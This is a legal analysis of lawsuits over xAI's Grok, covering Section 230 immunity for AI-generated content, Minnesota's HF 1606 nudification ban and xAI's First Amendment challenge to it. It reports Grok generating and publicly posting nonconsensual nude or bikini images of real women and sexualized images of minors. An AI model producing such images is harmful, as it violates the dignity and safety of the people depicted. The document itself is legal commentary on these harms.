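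The result would be different if a user uploaded a picture that was already illegal and asked Grok to brighten it. That edit would be closer to correcting the spelling, because it would have nothing to do with what makes the picture illegal.

xAI's position is weakest when the user leaves more of the decision to the model. In August 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*, Grok's "spicy" video mode sometimes showed women fully naked but showed men only shirtless. If a user chose "spicy" without asking for nudity, Grok determined how much of the woman's body to show. That makes the mode more like the menus on Roommates.com than like its blank box, although nobody had to use it.

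### The argument that Grok's pictures are xAI's own content

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who co-wrote Section 230, told Gizmodo in January that AI chatbots "are not protected by Section 230 for content they generate". He called on the states to act if the Justice Department would not. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that two states, including Oregon, sued ten months later. Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who wrote the law with Wyden, agrees that it does not cover chatbots, according to Brown.

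Judges give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after passing it, so these statements by Wyden and Cox don't settle the question. But they have a good argument from the text, because Section 230 protects services from liability only for information that somebody else provided.

Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in February 2023, during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*. He said that AI can generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content and "is not protected". Those four verbs come from Section 230's definition of the software it covers, which also includes software that displays, searches, organizes or translates content but does not mention software that creates it.

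Gorsuch's remark is not a ruling. He was asking a lawyer to assume the point so he could ask about YouTube's recommendations, and the Supreme Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

In comments to Axios about Grok, Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, said that X would be immune if a third party had created the image, but that the protection "does not automatically apply" when people create images with the company's own AI tools.

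### The argument that the user provides the content

xAI's best argument is that the user chose both the victim and the act, and that Grok would not have made the picture without the user's request. If the picture is illegal mainly because the person shown did not consent to it, the user contributed most of the illegality.

Louis Shaheen, a practicing lawyer, reaches a similar conclusion in an article summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*. He thinks the wording of Section 230 protects AI companies because their models' output stems from what users type. He considers this protection too broad and harmful, and would limit it to companies that take steps to prevent harm.

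Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that a generative tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. On that view, Grok is as neutral as a search engine. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, relies on *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). In that case, a man died after buying drugs from someone he met on a social network, and the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the features that had recommended groups and sent him notifications.

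*Dyroff* is not much help to xAI because other users had written everything the site recommended. Crowell & Moring also discusses *Force*, where Facebook's protection depended on its not having created the content. xAI would have to prove that it did not create Grok's pictures.

The claim that Grok treats every request alike is also factually doubtful. xAI decides what Grok will refuse, tells it how to interpret words such as "teenage" and sells a mode for adult content. Some of those decisions directly affect whether a picture shows nudity. Having many lawful uses doesn't make Grok a neutral tool with respect to the content it adds.

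xAI could also argue that third parties provided the content through the photographs Grok learned from, so that Grok only rearranges what others have made. The Daily Journal addresses this "remix" argument in an article on defamation by chatbots, and argues that it should fail if the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. The same answer works for a nudified picture. Nobody ever took a nude photo of that woman on that beach.

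The arguments against xAI seem stronger overall. The user's choices are a good reason to hold the user liable as well, but Congress defined a content provider as anyone responsible "in part" for creating or developing the content, so those choices don't by themselves protect xAI.

### The 2026 rulings on AI-made advertisements

As of January 2026, American courts had not decided whether a generative model creates content or only hosts it, according to *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026). On March 24, a federal judge in northern California issued two rulings that came close to answering the question.

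Both cases concerned Facebook advertisements for fraudulent investments in Chinese stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates text and images for an advertiser's message. Meta claimed Section 230 protection, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case on that ground. He reasoned that the tool needed the scammers' "inspiration", but that the resulting language "is still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

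In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers had created the content and Meta's tools for spreading it were neutral.

The two rulings make a useful comparison because they involved the same judge, company and type of fraud, but only the *Bouck* plaintiffs had alleged that Meta's AI made part of the advertisement. Grok's pictures are like the advertisements in *Bouck* in this respect, and a picture that Grok generates from a one-line request contains more of the company's work than an advertisement that AI has only polished.

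xAI could still find something to use in *Suddeth*. Seeborg described the "core illegality" there as the scammers' choice to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and pretend that they had endorsed the investments. Grok's users also chose whose likeness to use. But the scammers in *Suddeth* had provided the false endorsement as well, whereas Grok's users did not provide the false body.

*Bouck* is encouraging for the plaintiffs, but it leaves the question far from settled. Seeborg assumed the allegations were true, as judges must at that stage. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns that his decision does not bind other judges and that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

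In June, Seeborg dismissed the case because a federal statute bars state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy certain securities. The plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped write the advertisements, which made their case one about Meta's own false statements. In July, a judge in the same district dismissed two similar suits, by plaintiffs named Daigneau and Irving, for the same reason.

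The people suing xAI face a milder version of that problem. To defeat Section 230, they need to argue that xAI itself created the picture, while their product liability claim requires them to argue that the defect is in Grok's design and not in what a picture expresses. They can argue both, since manufacturers create what their machines produce, but xAI will try to use each argument against the other.

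In *Bouck*, Meta argued that no person had noticed the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. Judge Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software and could not rely on that choice to claim ignorance. xAI will probably make the same argument about pictures that no employee saw. Goldman criticizes Seeborg for dealing so briefly with the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. The ruling does not remove the need to prove knowledge under CSAM law.

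Other courts also seem increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a company asks them to dismiss a case at the outset, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

*Bouck* suggests that xAI has little Section 230 protection for generating a picture, whether a user requests it in Grok's app or through another company's software. Stability AI's position is different when people run Stable Diffusion on their own computers, because a claim that it released a dangerous model may not treat the company as a publisher.

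### Pictures that @Grok posted

When @Grok posts a picture, xAI is publishing something its own model made, so its case for Section 230 protection is at least as weak for posting the picture as for generating it. X has a better argument because it is a legally separate company and can say that the picture came from "another" provider and that X only displayed it.

An early decision supports X. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), AOL had paid the gossip writer Matt Drudge for his column, promoted him and kept the right to edit what he wrote. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., still held that Section 230 protected AOL when Drudge published a false story about a White House aide. By that reasoning, X could integrate Grok closely into its network and remain protected.

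But AOL did not own Drudge and had no part in writing the story. X and xAI belong to the same corporate group, and X gave users a feature for altering photos just before the surge. If X's own engineers helped build or run the system that made the pictures, X may have been partly responsible for creating them. The companies' internal records should show who did that work.

Plaintiffs might also cite *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl died after trying a choking "challenge" from a video that TikTok had recommended to her. The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. Plaintiffs could argue that a picture posted by a platform's AI account is even more clearly the platform's own speech than a recommendation is.

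However, *Anderson* is a shaky precedent. As Goldman points out, the Third Circuit acknowledged that its view conflicted with decisions of seven other federal appeals courts. At least one California judge has rejected its reasoning, and the main lawsuits over Grok are outside the Third Circuit. The plaintiffs do not need *Anderson* for @Grok's posts, because that case was about TikTok recommending a video that somebody else made, while @Grok posts pictures that Grok itself generated. *Anderson* would matter more if X's algorithms promoted pictures that users had reposted.

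### Copies that users repost

Section 230 protects X best when a user saves a picture from Grok and posts it again. The user provided that post, and leaving it up is an ordinary publishing decision. Since *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), courts have generally held that the protection continues even after someone tells the platform that the material is unlawful. If a woman reported such a copy and X ignored her, she would probably have no claim against X under state law. She would have to rely on the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty, if the picture showed enough to count as an intimate image.

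Plaintiffs could answer that a repost does not change who created the picture. That is a good argument against xAI, which created it, but it works against X only if a court treats the two companies as one or finds that X helped to make the picture.

Cases about stored CSAM show that it is hard to hold a host liable. In *Amy v. Apple*, survivors of abuse sued Apple for dropping a plan to scan iCloud for known CSAM, and their suit was dismissed in 2026. Apple had not made the images, so the case offers little guidance on xAI's liability for what Grok generates. It is more relevant to anyone suing X over reposts, who may face the same difficulty.

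X has also used Section 230 to attack state laws on election deepfakes, with mixed results. In California, Judge John Mendez struck down a law that required platforms to remove such deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. According to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*, he said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos". Unlike pictures that users post, a picture that Grok made plainly does not fit that description.

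X argued that Section 230 overrides a Minnesota law that punishes people who knowingly share a deepfake in order to hurt a candidate or influence an election. internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains that a judge let X pursue this claim while another case tested the law's constitutionality. Judge Laura Provinzino later dismissed the claim because X lacked standing, meaning that it had not shown the law was likely to harm it. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X's lawyer admitted the company had no evidence that it ever shared deepfakes with that intent. Provinzino did not decide whether Section 230 overrides the state law, so her ruling should not count against X's reading of Section 230.

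### Claims about design and the companies' own statements

Even for content that users provide, Section 230 applies only if the claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker. Plaintiffs therefore often say they are suing over a company's product or promises.

The Ninth Circuit accepted part of this approach in *Doe v. Twitter* (2025). It allowed the two boys' claim over the delay in reporting the video of them to NCMEC, and their claim that Twitter's system made CSAM too hard to report. But it held that Section 230 barred claims that Twitter had failed to remove the video or had helped it spread.

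Waldman told Axios that this ruling was a sign of what was coming for Grok. The ruling is weaker evidence of that than he suggests, because nobody disputed that users had posted the video. It could help people who say X made it hard to complain about Grok's pictures. According to MLex's *Plaintiffs suing Google, TikTok in US say win against X Corp* (2025), plaintiffs suing Google and TikTok have read the ruling more broadly, arguing that Section 230 does not cover defects in a platform's own products.

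Courts disagree about when Section 230 bars claims over a product's design. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit held in *Doe v. Grindr* that it barred a design claim over a dating app that had let a minor meet adult men. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state sue Meta over features that allegedly make Instagram addictive, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) reports.

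A claim about missing filters in Grok should be easier to bring than the one in *Grindr*, because a filter on Grok's output limits what xAI's own model produces, while a safer design in *Grindr* would have limited what other people could say to each other.

Section 230 is also a poor defense to claims that xAI or X lied about safety, because the companies made those statements themselves. But the statements still have to be promises. The plaintiffs in *Bouck* argued that Meta's rules against fraud committed it to keeping fraud off Facebook. Seeborg rejected this, reading the rules as duties that users had accepted. That was a contract claim, but the companies can make a similar argument when Virginia and Oregon rely on X's rules.

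### Whether xAI has used the defense

From the start, lawyers expected Section 230 to be important. In her complaint, Ashley St. Clair tries to pre-empt a Section 230 defense by calling what Grok generates and publishes "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge. In March, Miller (2026) suggested in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the Tennessee teenagers' case could test how far Section 230 reaches.

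No public report describes xAI relying on Section 230 in these cases so far, and no court has ruled on the defense in them. The xAI motions that KQED describes in the San José class action concerned other matters. xAI has not necessarily given up the defense. A company normally raises it when it asks for dismissal or answers the complaint, and xAI has spent much of its effort on where the cases should be heard.

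Other AI companies have also been slow to invoke Section 230. Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment when it asked a Florida judge to dismiss the suit over a teenager's suicide. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds, including ChatGPT's warnings that it can make mistakes. These companies may doubt that a Section 230 defense would work, or they may not want to lose the first major ruling on it.

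xAI has at least prepared the ground. It is challenging Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which a federal appeals court temporarily blocked on October 2, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). In that case, xAI described Grok Imagine's output as "images and videos that users create".

Minnesota has accepted this description to show that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites *Dyroff* and argues that Grok Imagine only helps users generate content. But if users create all of the content, xAI is closer to meeting the third requirement of Section 230. xAI could quote the brief in other cases, although Minnesota's argument does not bind the plaintiffs there.

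If xAI uses the defense and a judge rejects it, the company may have to hand over internal records and go through a trial before it can appeal. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and does not give companies a right to avoid being sued, so they usually cannot appeal as soon as a judge rejects the defense. Masnick (2026) criticizes the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* because he sees early dismissal of weak cases as the law's main benefit. A judge can still dismiss a claim early if the complaint itself shows that Section 230 bars it.

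### Bills to exclude AI output

Congress could settle the question by amending the law. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would end Section 230's protection against any claim based on a company using or providing generative AI. Fortune (2025) reports that Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting.

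The bill's wording would settle most disputes about Grok, because a plaintiff would not have to prove who created which part of a picture. It would also cover some companies that contribute very little, such as one whose AI corrects the grammar in a user's defamatory post, which *Roommates.com* would protect today.

In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 for all platforms two years after the bill's enactment. Repeal would remove X's protection for reposted pictures and any protection xAI has for making them, but it would also expose every other website to suits over what its users write.

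If the courts follow *Bouck*, Section 230 already does not protect xAI from claims over most of Grok's pictures. The bill to exclude AI output would then mainly save plaintiffs the time and expense of proving this, a smaller change than either side in the debate sometimes implies.

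## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools and the First Amendment

Most laws on intimate images apply to people who share the images. In 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban nudification tools outright, with a law usually called HF 1606 after its bill number. A company can owe up to $500,000 each time someone uses its service to nudify a picture, even if nobody at the company knew and the user never showed the picture to anyone. xAI sued before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, and an appeals court has stopped the state from enforcing it for now.

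In February, legislators heard from three women whose photos the same man had nudified, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. The women had known and trusted him, and he had done the same to dozens of others. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and that she did not know where the resulting images were. A ban on publishing such images does little for someone in her position, because no one can act on an image until somebody finds it.

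### What HF 1606 prohibits

Under the text in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, to "nudify" means to alter or generate a picture or video that meets two conditions:

- it shows an intimate part that an original, unaltered picture of an identifiable person did not show;
- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

HF 1606 takes its definition of an intimate part from Minnesota's sexual assault statute, which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. In that statute, the list mainly determines where it is a crime to touch someone, including through clothing. It is poorly suited to determining what a picture may show, because it does not require the body part to be bare and "breast of a human being" could include a man's chest.

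HF 1606 prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify pictures with it, or from nudifying pictures on a user's behalf, as @Grok did when it answered a public request. It also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service. The user who requests the picture is not liable under this law. A separate bill introduced in May, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5114* (2026), would make it a crime to nudify someone else's image.

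The law exempts tools that require the user's "technical skill," which it defines as a substantial use of individual skill and judgment by a human who directs or controls the output. Painting in a false body by hand would probably meet that definition, but typing one line to Grok would not. Some photo editors now also generate images from a written request, so the same program could be exempt for one feature and not for another.

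The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. At the maximum, a thousand pictures could cost xAI $500 million, about as much as SpaceX has set aside for possible losses on Grok and other claims. The person pictured can sue for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages and lawyers' fees. Those losses can include mental anguish, so she avoids the doubts about whether product liability law compensates for distress.

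A company can be liable under the law even if it did not know about the picture and was not careless. The law has no exception for people who agree to be pictured, or even for people who alter their own photos. It also has no safe harbor for companies that try in good faith to prevent these pictures, which xAI complains about in its lawsuit (Fortune, 2026). It applies only to claims that arose on or after August 1, 2026, so it does not cover the flood of Grok pictures in January.

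### How the law would apply to Grok's pictures

HF 1606 differs most from other laws in how it treats bikini pictures of adults. If Grok edits a photo of a woman in a long dress to put her in a bikini, the new picture shows her inner thighs and probably parts of her breasts and buttocks, which the dress covered. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover such a picture, but Minnesota has said that HF 1606 can. According to the state, the ban does not reach a picture of a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo, but it does reach one in which software has put a Speedo on someone photographed fully clothed.

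On that reading, the ban would cover much of what @Grok posted in January if Grok generated the same images while the law was in force. But whether the ban covers an image depends on the original photo. A woman who posts a picture of herself in a one-piece swimsuit has already shown most of the parts on the list. If Grok changes the swimsuit to a bikini, it may reveal nothing new except her stomach, which is not on the list.

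Nude pictures of adults made from ordinary photos most clearly violate Minnesota's ban. The company is liable as soon as the user gets the picture, even in a private chat, where the TAKE IT DOWN Act probably does not apply. Turning a real nude photo into a sex scene may not count as nudifying, even if it makes the picture much worse, because the original already showed the intimate parts. The federal Act would cover that picture if someone published it and the Act's other requirements were met.

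The definition does not mention age, so the same rules apply to minors. A picture of a real 14-year-old in a bikini is usually neither CSAM nor an intimate image under federal law, but HF 1606 can cover it if she was dressed in the original. If the picture showed her nude, she would not have to prove that it was a lascivious exhibition or that xAI knew about it, so her claim would be much easier than one under Masha's Law, though without the fixed $150,000. HF 1606 does not cover pictures of invented children, because they show no identifiable person.

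### *X.AI v. Ellison*

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, five days before the law was due to take effect. Two days later it asked for an emergency order. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31. In his *Order* (Frank, 2026), he noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that any harm was not immediate. He had directed the two sides to discuss leaving things as they were until he could hear the dispute on a normal schedule, but they could not agree, so he set a hearing for August 19.

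xAI was then asking for a preliminary injunction, which would stop enforcement while the lawsuit continued. To get one, a company normally has to show that it is likely to win and that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair later. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest.

On September 4, Frank again refused to block the law. He wrote that xAI's delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. He found that the balance of harms favored the state "steeply", partly because legislators had approved the law by 197 votes to 1 and xAI did not dispute that these pictures cause harm. Klasfeld reports that the order also relied on CCDH's estimates, but treated images that only *appeared*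 to show children as images of children.

The judge did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, so his ruling is little guide to who should win the case. MPR News (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he might consider a permanent injunction later.

*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had by then already changed Grok in Minnesota. This fits the policy X announced in January of blocking some pictures only where they are illegal. According to the state, an xAI witness described the image-editing feature as something the company can selectively turn off. The state uses this as evidence that compliance puts little burden on xAI. But it could also help xAI, because if the company had to turn off lawful edits to avoid unlawful ones, the law was already limiting what people in Minnesota could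 create.

On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, sided with xAI and halted enforcement during the appeal. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order is a little surprising because the same court had recently upheld a refusal to block Minnesota's law on political deepfakes in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), where the challengers had also waited. The judges may think xAI has a good case, but an unexplained order is weak evidence of that.

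The order may also protect xAI less than it appears to. xAI had asked Frank to stop enforcement of the law against xAI, and Ellison is the only defendant. An order against him would not ordinarily prevent a woman from suing under the law in state court, although a judge there might wait for the appeal to be decided. If the state eventually wins, it could try to collect penalties for pictures made in August and September, when the law was in force.

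The appeal was still pending on November 4, when the legal scholar Kosseff (2026) discussed it in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*. No later ruling is known, so the pause appears to still be in place in December.

### Is generating a picture speech, and whose?

The First Amendment protects pictures as well as words, and the state does not deny that people can express themselves with AI images. It argues that any such speech belongs to the users. In its August brief, the state says that xAI merely provides a tool, and that a company does not speak by offering software that other people use to create something.

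The state compares Grok to other technology that courts have let governments regulate. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), the D.C. Circuit upheld a ban on supplying tools that break the digital locks on films and books. The court said selling them was like selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores, an activity that has little to do with reading. In 2026 the Third Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge over computer code for 3D-printing guns because the challengers had not shown that the code was expressive.

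These comparisons are imperfect because the feature that Minnesota bans, unlike a lock pick or a printed gun, produces a picture, and a court has to look at that picture to decide whether the company broke the law. xAI can cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Paper and ink are not speech, but the tax burdened people who needed them to speak. The state answers that the newspaper was itself a speaker and xAI is not.

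Courts have barely begun to consider whether an AI company is a speaker. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ if a company left those choices to an AI system. At an early stage of the Character Technologies case, a Florida judge was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output.

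A similar ruling would help xAI, because it might not need to show that Grok's pictures are its own speech. Companies can sometimes assert their customers' rights, especially when they argue that a law bans too much speech. The state says xAI is a poor representative because it forbids users to undress real people and has sued one of them, Terry Harwood. That argument is fair for nude pictures made without consent, but the pictures most in dispute are jokes and harmless swimwear edits. xAI presumably wants to keep selling those, so its interests match its users'.

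### A product rule or a rule about content

How closely a court examines the law depends on whether the law targets speech because of its content. If it does, strict scrutiny applies, and the state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that no less restrictive means would achieve the same goal. If the law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, intermediate scrutiny applies, and the law may burden some speech but not substantially more than necessary.

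Minnesota says HF 1606 regulates whether a product can have a particular feature. The state also argues that nudity is not inherently expressive and that the law treats pictures of politicians and pop stars alike. It relies on *City of Austin v. Reagan National* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that a rule about billboards could be content-neutral even though officials had to read each sign to apply it.

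But that rule depended on whether a sign was on the same property as the business it advertised, while Minnesota's depends on what a picture shows, which looks much more like regulating content. The AEI makes a related argument about the Character Technologies case, saying that framing a claim as one about faulty design does not remove the First Amendment problem when the alleged harm comes entirely from what the chatbot said. xAI can similarly argue that the only thing wrong with the banned feature is what appears in the picture.

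The state also cites *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a law against sharing real nude pictures without consent and upheld it. The state wrongly presents the decision as showing that such pictures have no constitutional protection. The court upheld the law partly because it required the defendant to share the picture intentionally, took account of consent and had several exemptions. HF 1606 does not require that intent and has only one exemption, for technical skill.

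### Swimwear, satire and consent

xAI is mainly asking the court to strike down the law as a whole, before the state has applied it to anyone. *Moody* made such challenges harder. A company must now show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which requires evidence about the full range of cases.

The state has a good argument here. xAI does not dispute that Minnesota can ban CSAM, and it says it made more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026. It has given no comparable figure for the lawful pictures the ban would stop. Examples such as coloring pages do not help its case, since nobody thinks the law covers them. But the NCMEC figure is not a count of pictures Grok generated, and it does not show how many adults use Grok to see themselves in swimwear. Neither side has yet made the comparison that *Moody* requires.

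xAI's best examples are pictures that break the law as written but harm nobody:

- **Swimwear and bare chests.** xAI objects that the list of intimate parts includes parts people show in public every day. The state replies that the harm comes from showing a part of someone's body that they did not choose to show in that picture.
- **Satire.** According to Gizmodo, xAI submitted a picture that turns J.D. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, and Chris Christie, who used to govern New Jersey, into sumo wrestlers. The state says the law exempts parody because a picture counts only if viewers would believe what it shows.
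- **Consent.** A woman may want to alter her own photo. The state replies that she can take a real nude photo instead.

The reply on satire is doubtful. HF 1606's test is whether viewers would believe that the *body part* belongs to the person, not whether they would believe the scene happened. Viewers of a picture of two governors wrestling shirtless may all know that the match never took place and still believe the bare chests are the governors' own. The state also seems unsure, because it says in one paragraph that a satirical picture of a shirtless politician is fine as long as nobody uses an automatic tool to make it, and in the next that the law fully exempts satire.

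The reply on consent works for an ordinary nude photo, but not for a picture of something that does not exist yet, such as how a patient might look after breast reconstruction. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) raises the same two concerns in its headline. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban on virtual child pornography partly because it covered too much protected material, so HF 1606's good purpose will not be enough to make it constitutional.

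A court could instead read the law narrowly. The state suggests asking the Minnesota Supreme Court what "intimate part" means. If that court limited the term to bare genitals, buttocks and women's breasts, the law would no longer cover most of the harmless examples. It would also no longer cover most bikini pictures, and covering those is its biggest advantage over the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Minnesota may have to accept that loss to keep the rest of the law.

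### Liability without knowledge

The law's most serious problem may be that it doesn't require any particular state of mind. xAI says HF 1606 would deter AI companies, including those that forbid nudification and enforce their rules. The Supreme Court had the same worry about booksellers in *Smith v. California*.

The figures make this concern plausible. Suppose users in Minnesota make a million requests for forbidden pictures and xAI's filters stop 99.9 percent of them. The thousand that get through could still cost xAI $500 million. To avoid that, a company might block every edit that shows skin, or stop editing pictures of people altogether. Many users would then be unable to make lawful pictures because of a few users' requests.

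*Smith* was a criminal case and HF 1606 is a civil law, but the Supreme Court has also limited civil liability for speech. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it held that states cannot make a publisher pay for defaming a private person unless the publisher was at fault, which can mean negligence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a criminal case about threats, it required prosecutors to prove at least recklessness. The First Amendment does not protect threats, but the Court wanted to avoid deterring lawful speech that comes close to being a threat.

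Kosseff describes HF 1606 as a strict liability law and thinks the Eighth Circuit's decision may settle what state of mind AI companies must have before a state can hold them liable. But Frank ruled against xAI because of delay and a lack of irreparable harm, so the Eighth Circuit could decide the appeal on those points without interpreting the First Amendment.

The state argues that xAI plainly knows how to find illegal uses of Grok and has still failed to stop them, so it should not be able to claim ignorance. That may well be true, but it is an argument that xAI was reckless, and a law that required recklessness would also cover a reckless company. The state also argues more broadly that it is regulating a product, and that manufacturers are often strictly liable for defective products. If a court accepts that Grok's editing feature is simply a product, *Smith* matters much less. However,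 MTSU notes that product liability claims generally raise First Amendment issues when they target what an AI system produces.

xAI also differs from a bookseller, who does not write the books. Grok makes each picture, and the company says its software checks every output, so it can examine its stock in a way that a bookshop can't. This is a good reason to expect more care from xAI. It does not justify liability for every mistake, because no filter is perfect.

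### The Justice Department and the civil liberties groups

In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views in a case it is not part of. *Saturday Rewind* (Klasfeld, 2026) describes the filing as effectively supporting xAI. The department argued that Minnesota's law goes much further than federal law and could stifle AI technology. State Representative Jessica Hanson, the bill's chief author, criticized the administration for backing Musk's company.

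A state law can be stricter than federal law and still be constitutional. The comparison matters because, under strict scrutiny, Minnesota has to explain why less restrictive laws are not enough. The state argues that bans on sharing deal with pictures after they are made instead of preventing them from being made. Under those bans, someone has to discover the picture, find a platform willing to remove it and identify an offender whom Minnesota can reach, and more than half of victims do not know who targeted them.

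This argument is persuasive about laws that punish only sharing, but it does not explain why a law aimed at the tool could not also require recklessness and allow for consent. California, for example, requires recklessness in its new rule for those who aid the people making and sharing these images, although that rule applies only if someone discloses the image.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota (ACLU) is closer to this middle position than the Justice Department is. It acknowledged the harm these pictures cause and said it had talked with legislators about remedies like those for defamation, where a plaintiff has to prove fault. But it said the final law "does not strike that balance", as quoted in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI*. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, also thought some of the law's language went too far, according to Klasfeld.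 The state answers such criticism by arguing that the technical skill exemption and the realism requirement already leave people other ways to express themselves.

### Section 230 and other states

Section 230 has played little part in the case so far. The state's briefs do not discuss it as a defense, and neither of Frank's rulings is reported to have depended on it. HF 1606 expressly leaves Section 230 unchanged, so xAI could still raise it if the state or a victim brought a claim against the company over a particular picture, though the defense is weak for pictures that Grok generated. FindLaw reports that in X's separate case against Minnesota's law on political deepfakes, the judge dismissed the Section 230 claim, after which the First Amendment challenge was still pending but on hold.

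Other states have passed similar laws that don't go as far. Texas and California have laws aimed at operators of nudification services, while Florida and Utah require platforms to remove intimate images on request, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)*. A law limited to services that exist mainly to make sexual deepfakes, like California's rules for suppliers, affects fewer lawful pictures and is easier to defend, but it does not cover Grok.

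A First Amendment ruling from the Eighth Circuit would bind federal trial courts in its seven states, including Arkansas. Two families sued xAI there in July 2026, alleging that Grok had made CSAM of their daughters, both under 15. Their cases do not depend on HF 1606, and the First Amendment does not protect CSAM of real children. But if the Eighth Circuit decided that a state cannot hold an AI company liable for a picture without proof of fault, xAI could cite that ruling against any strict liability claim the families bring.
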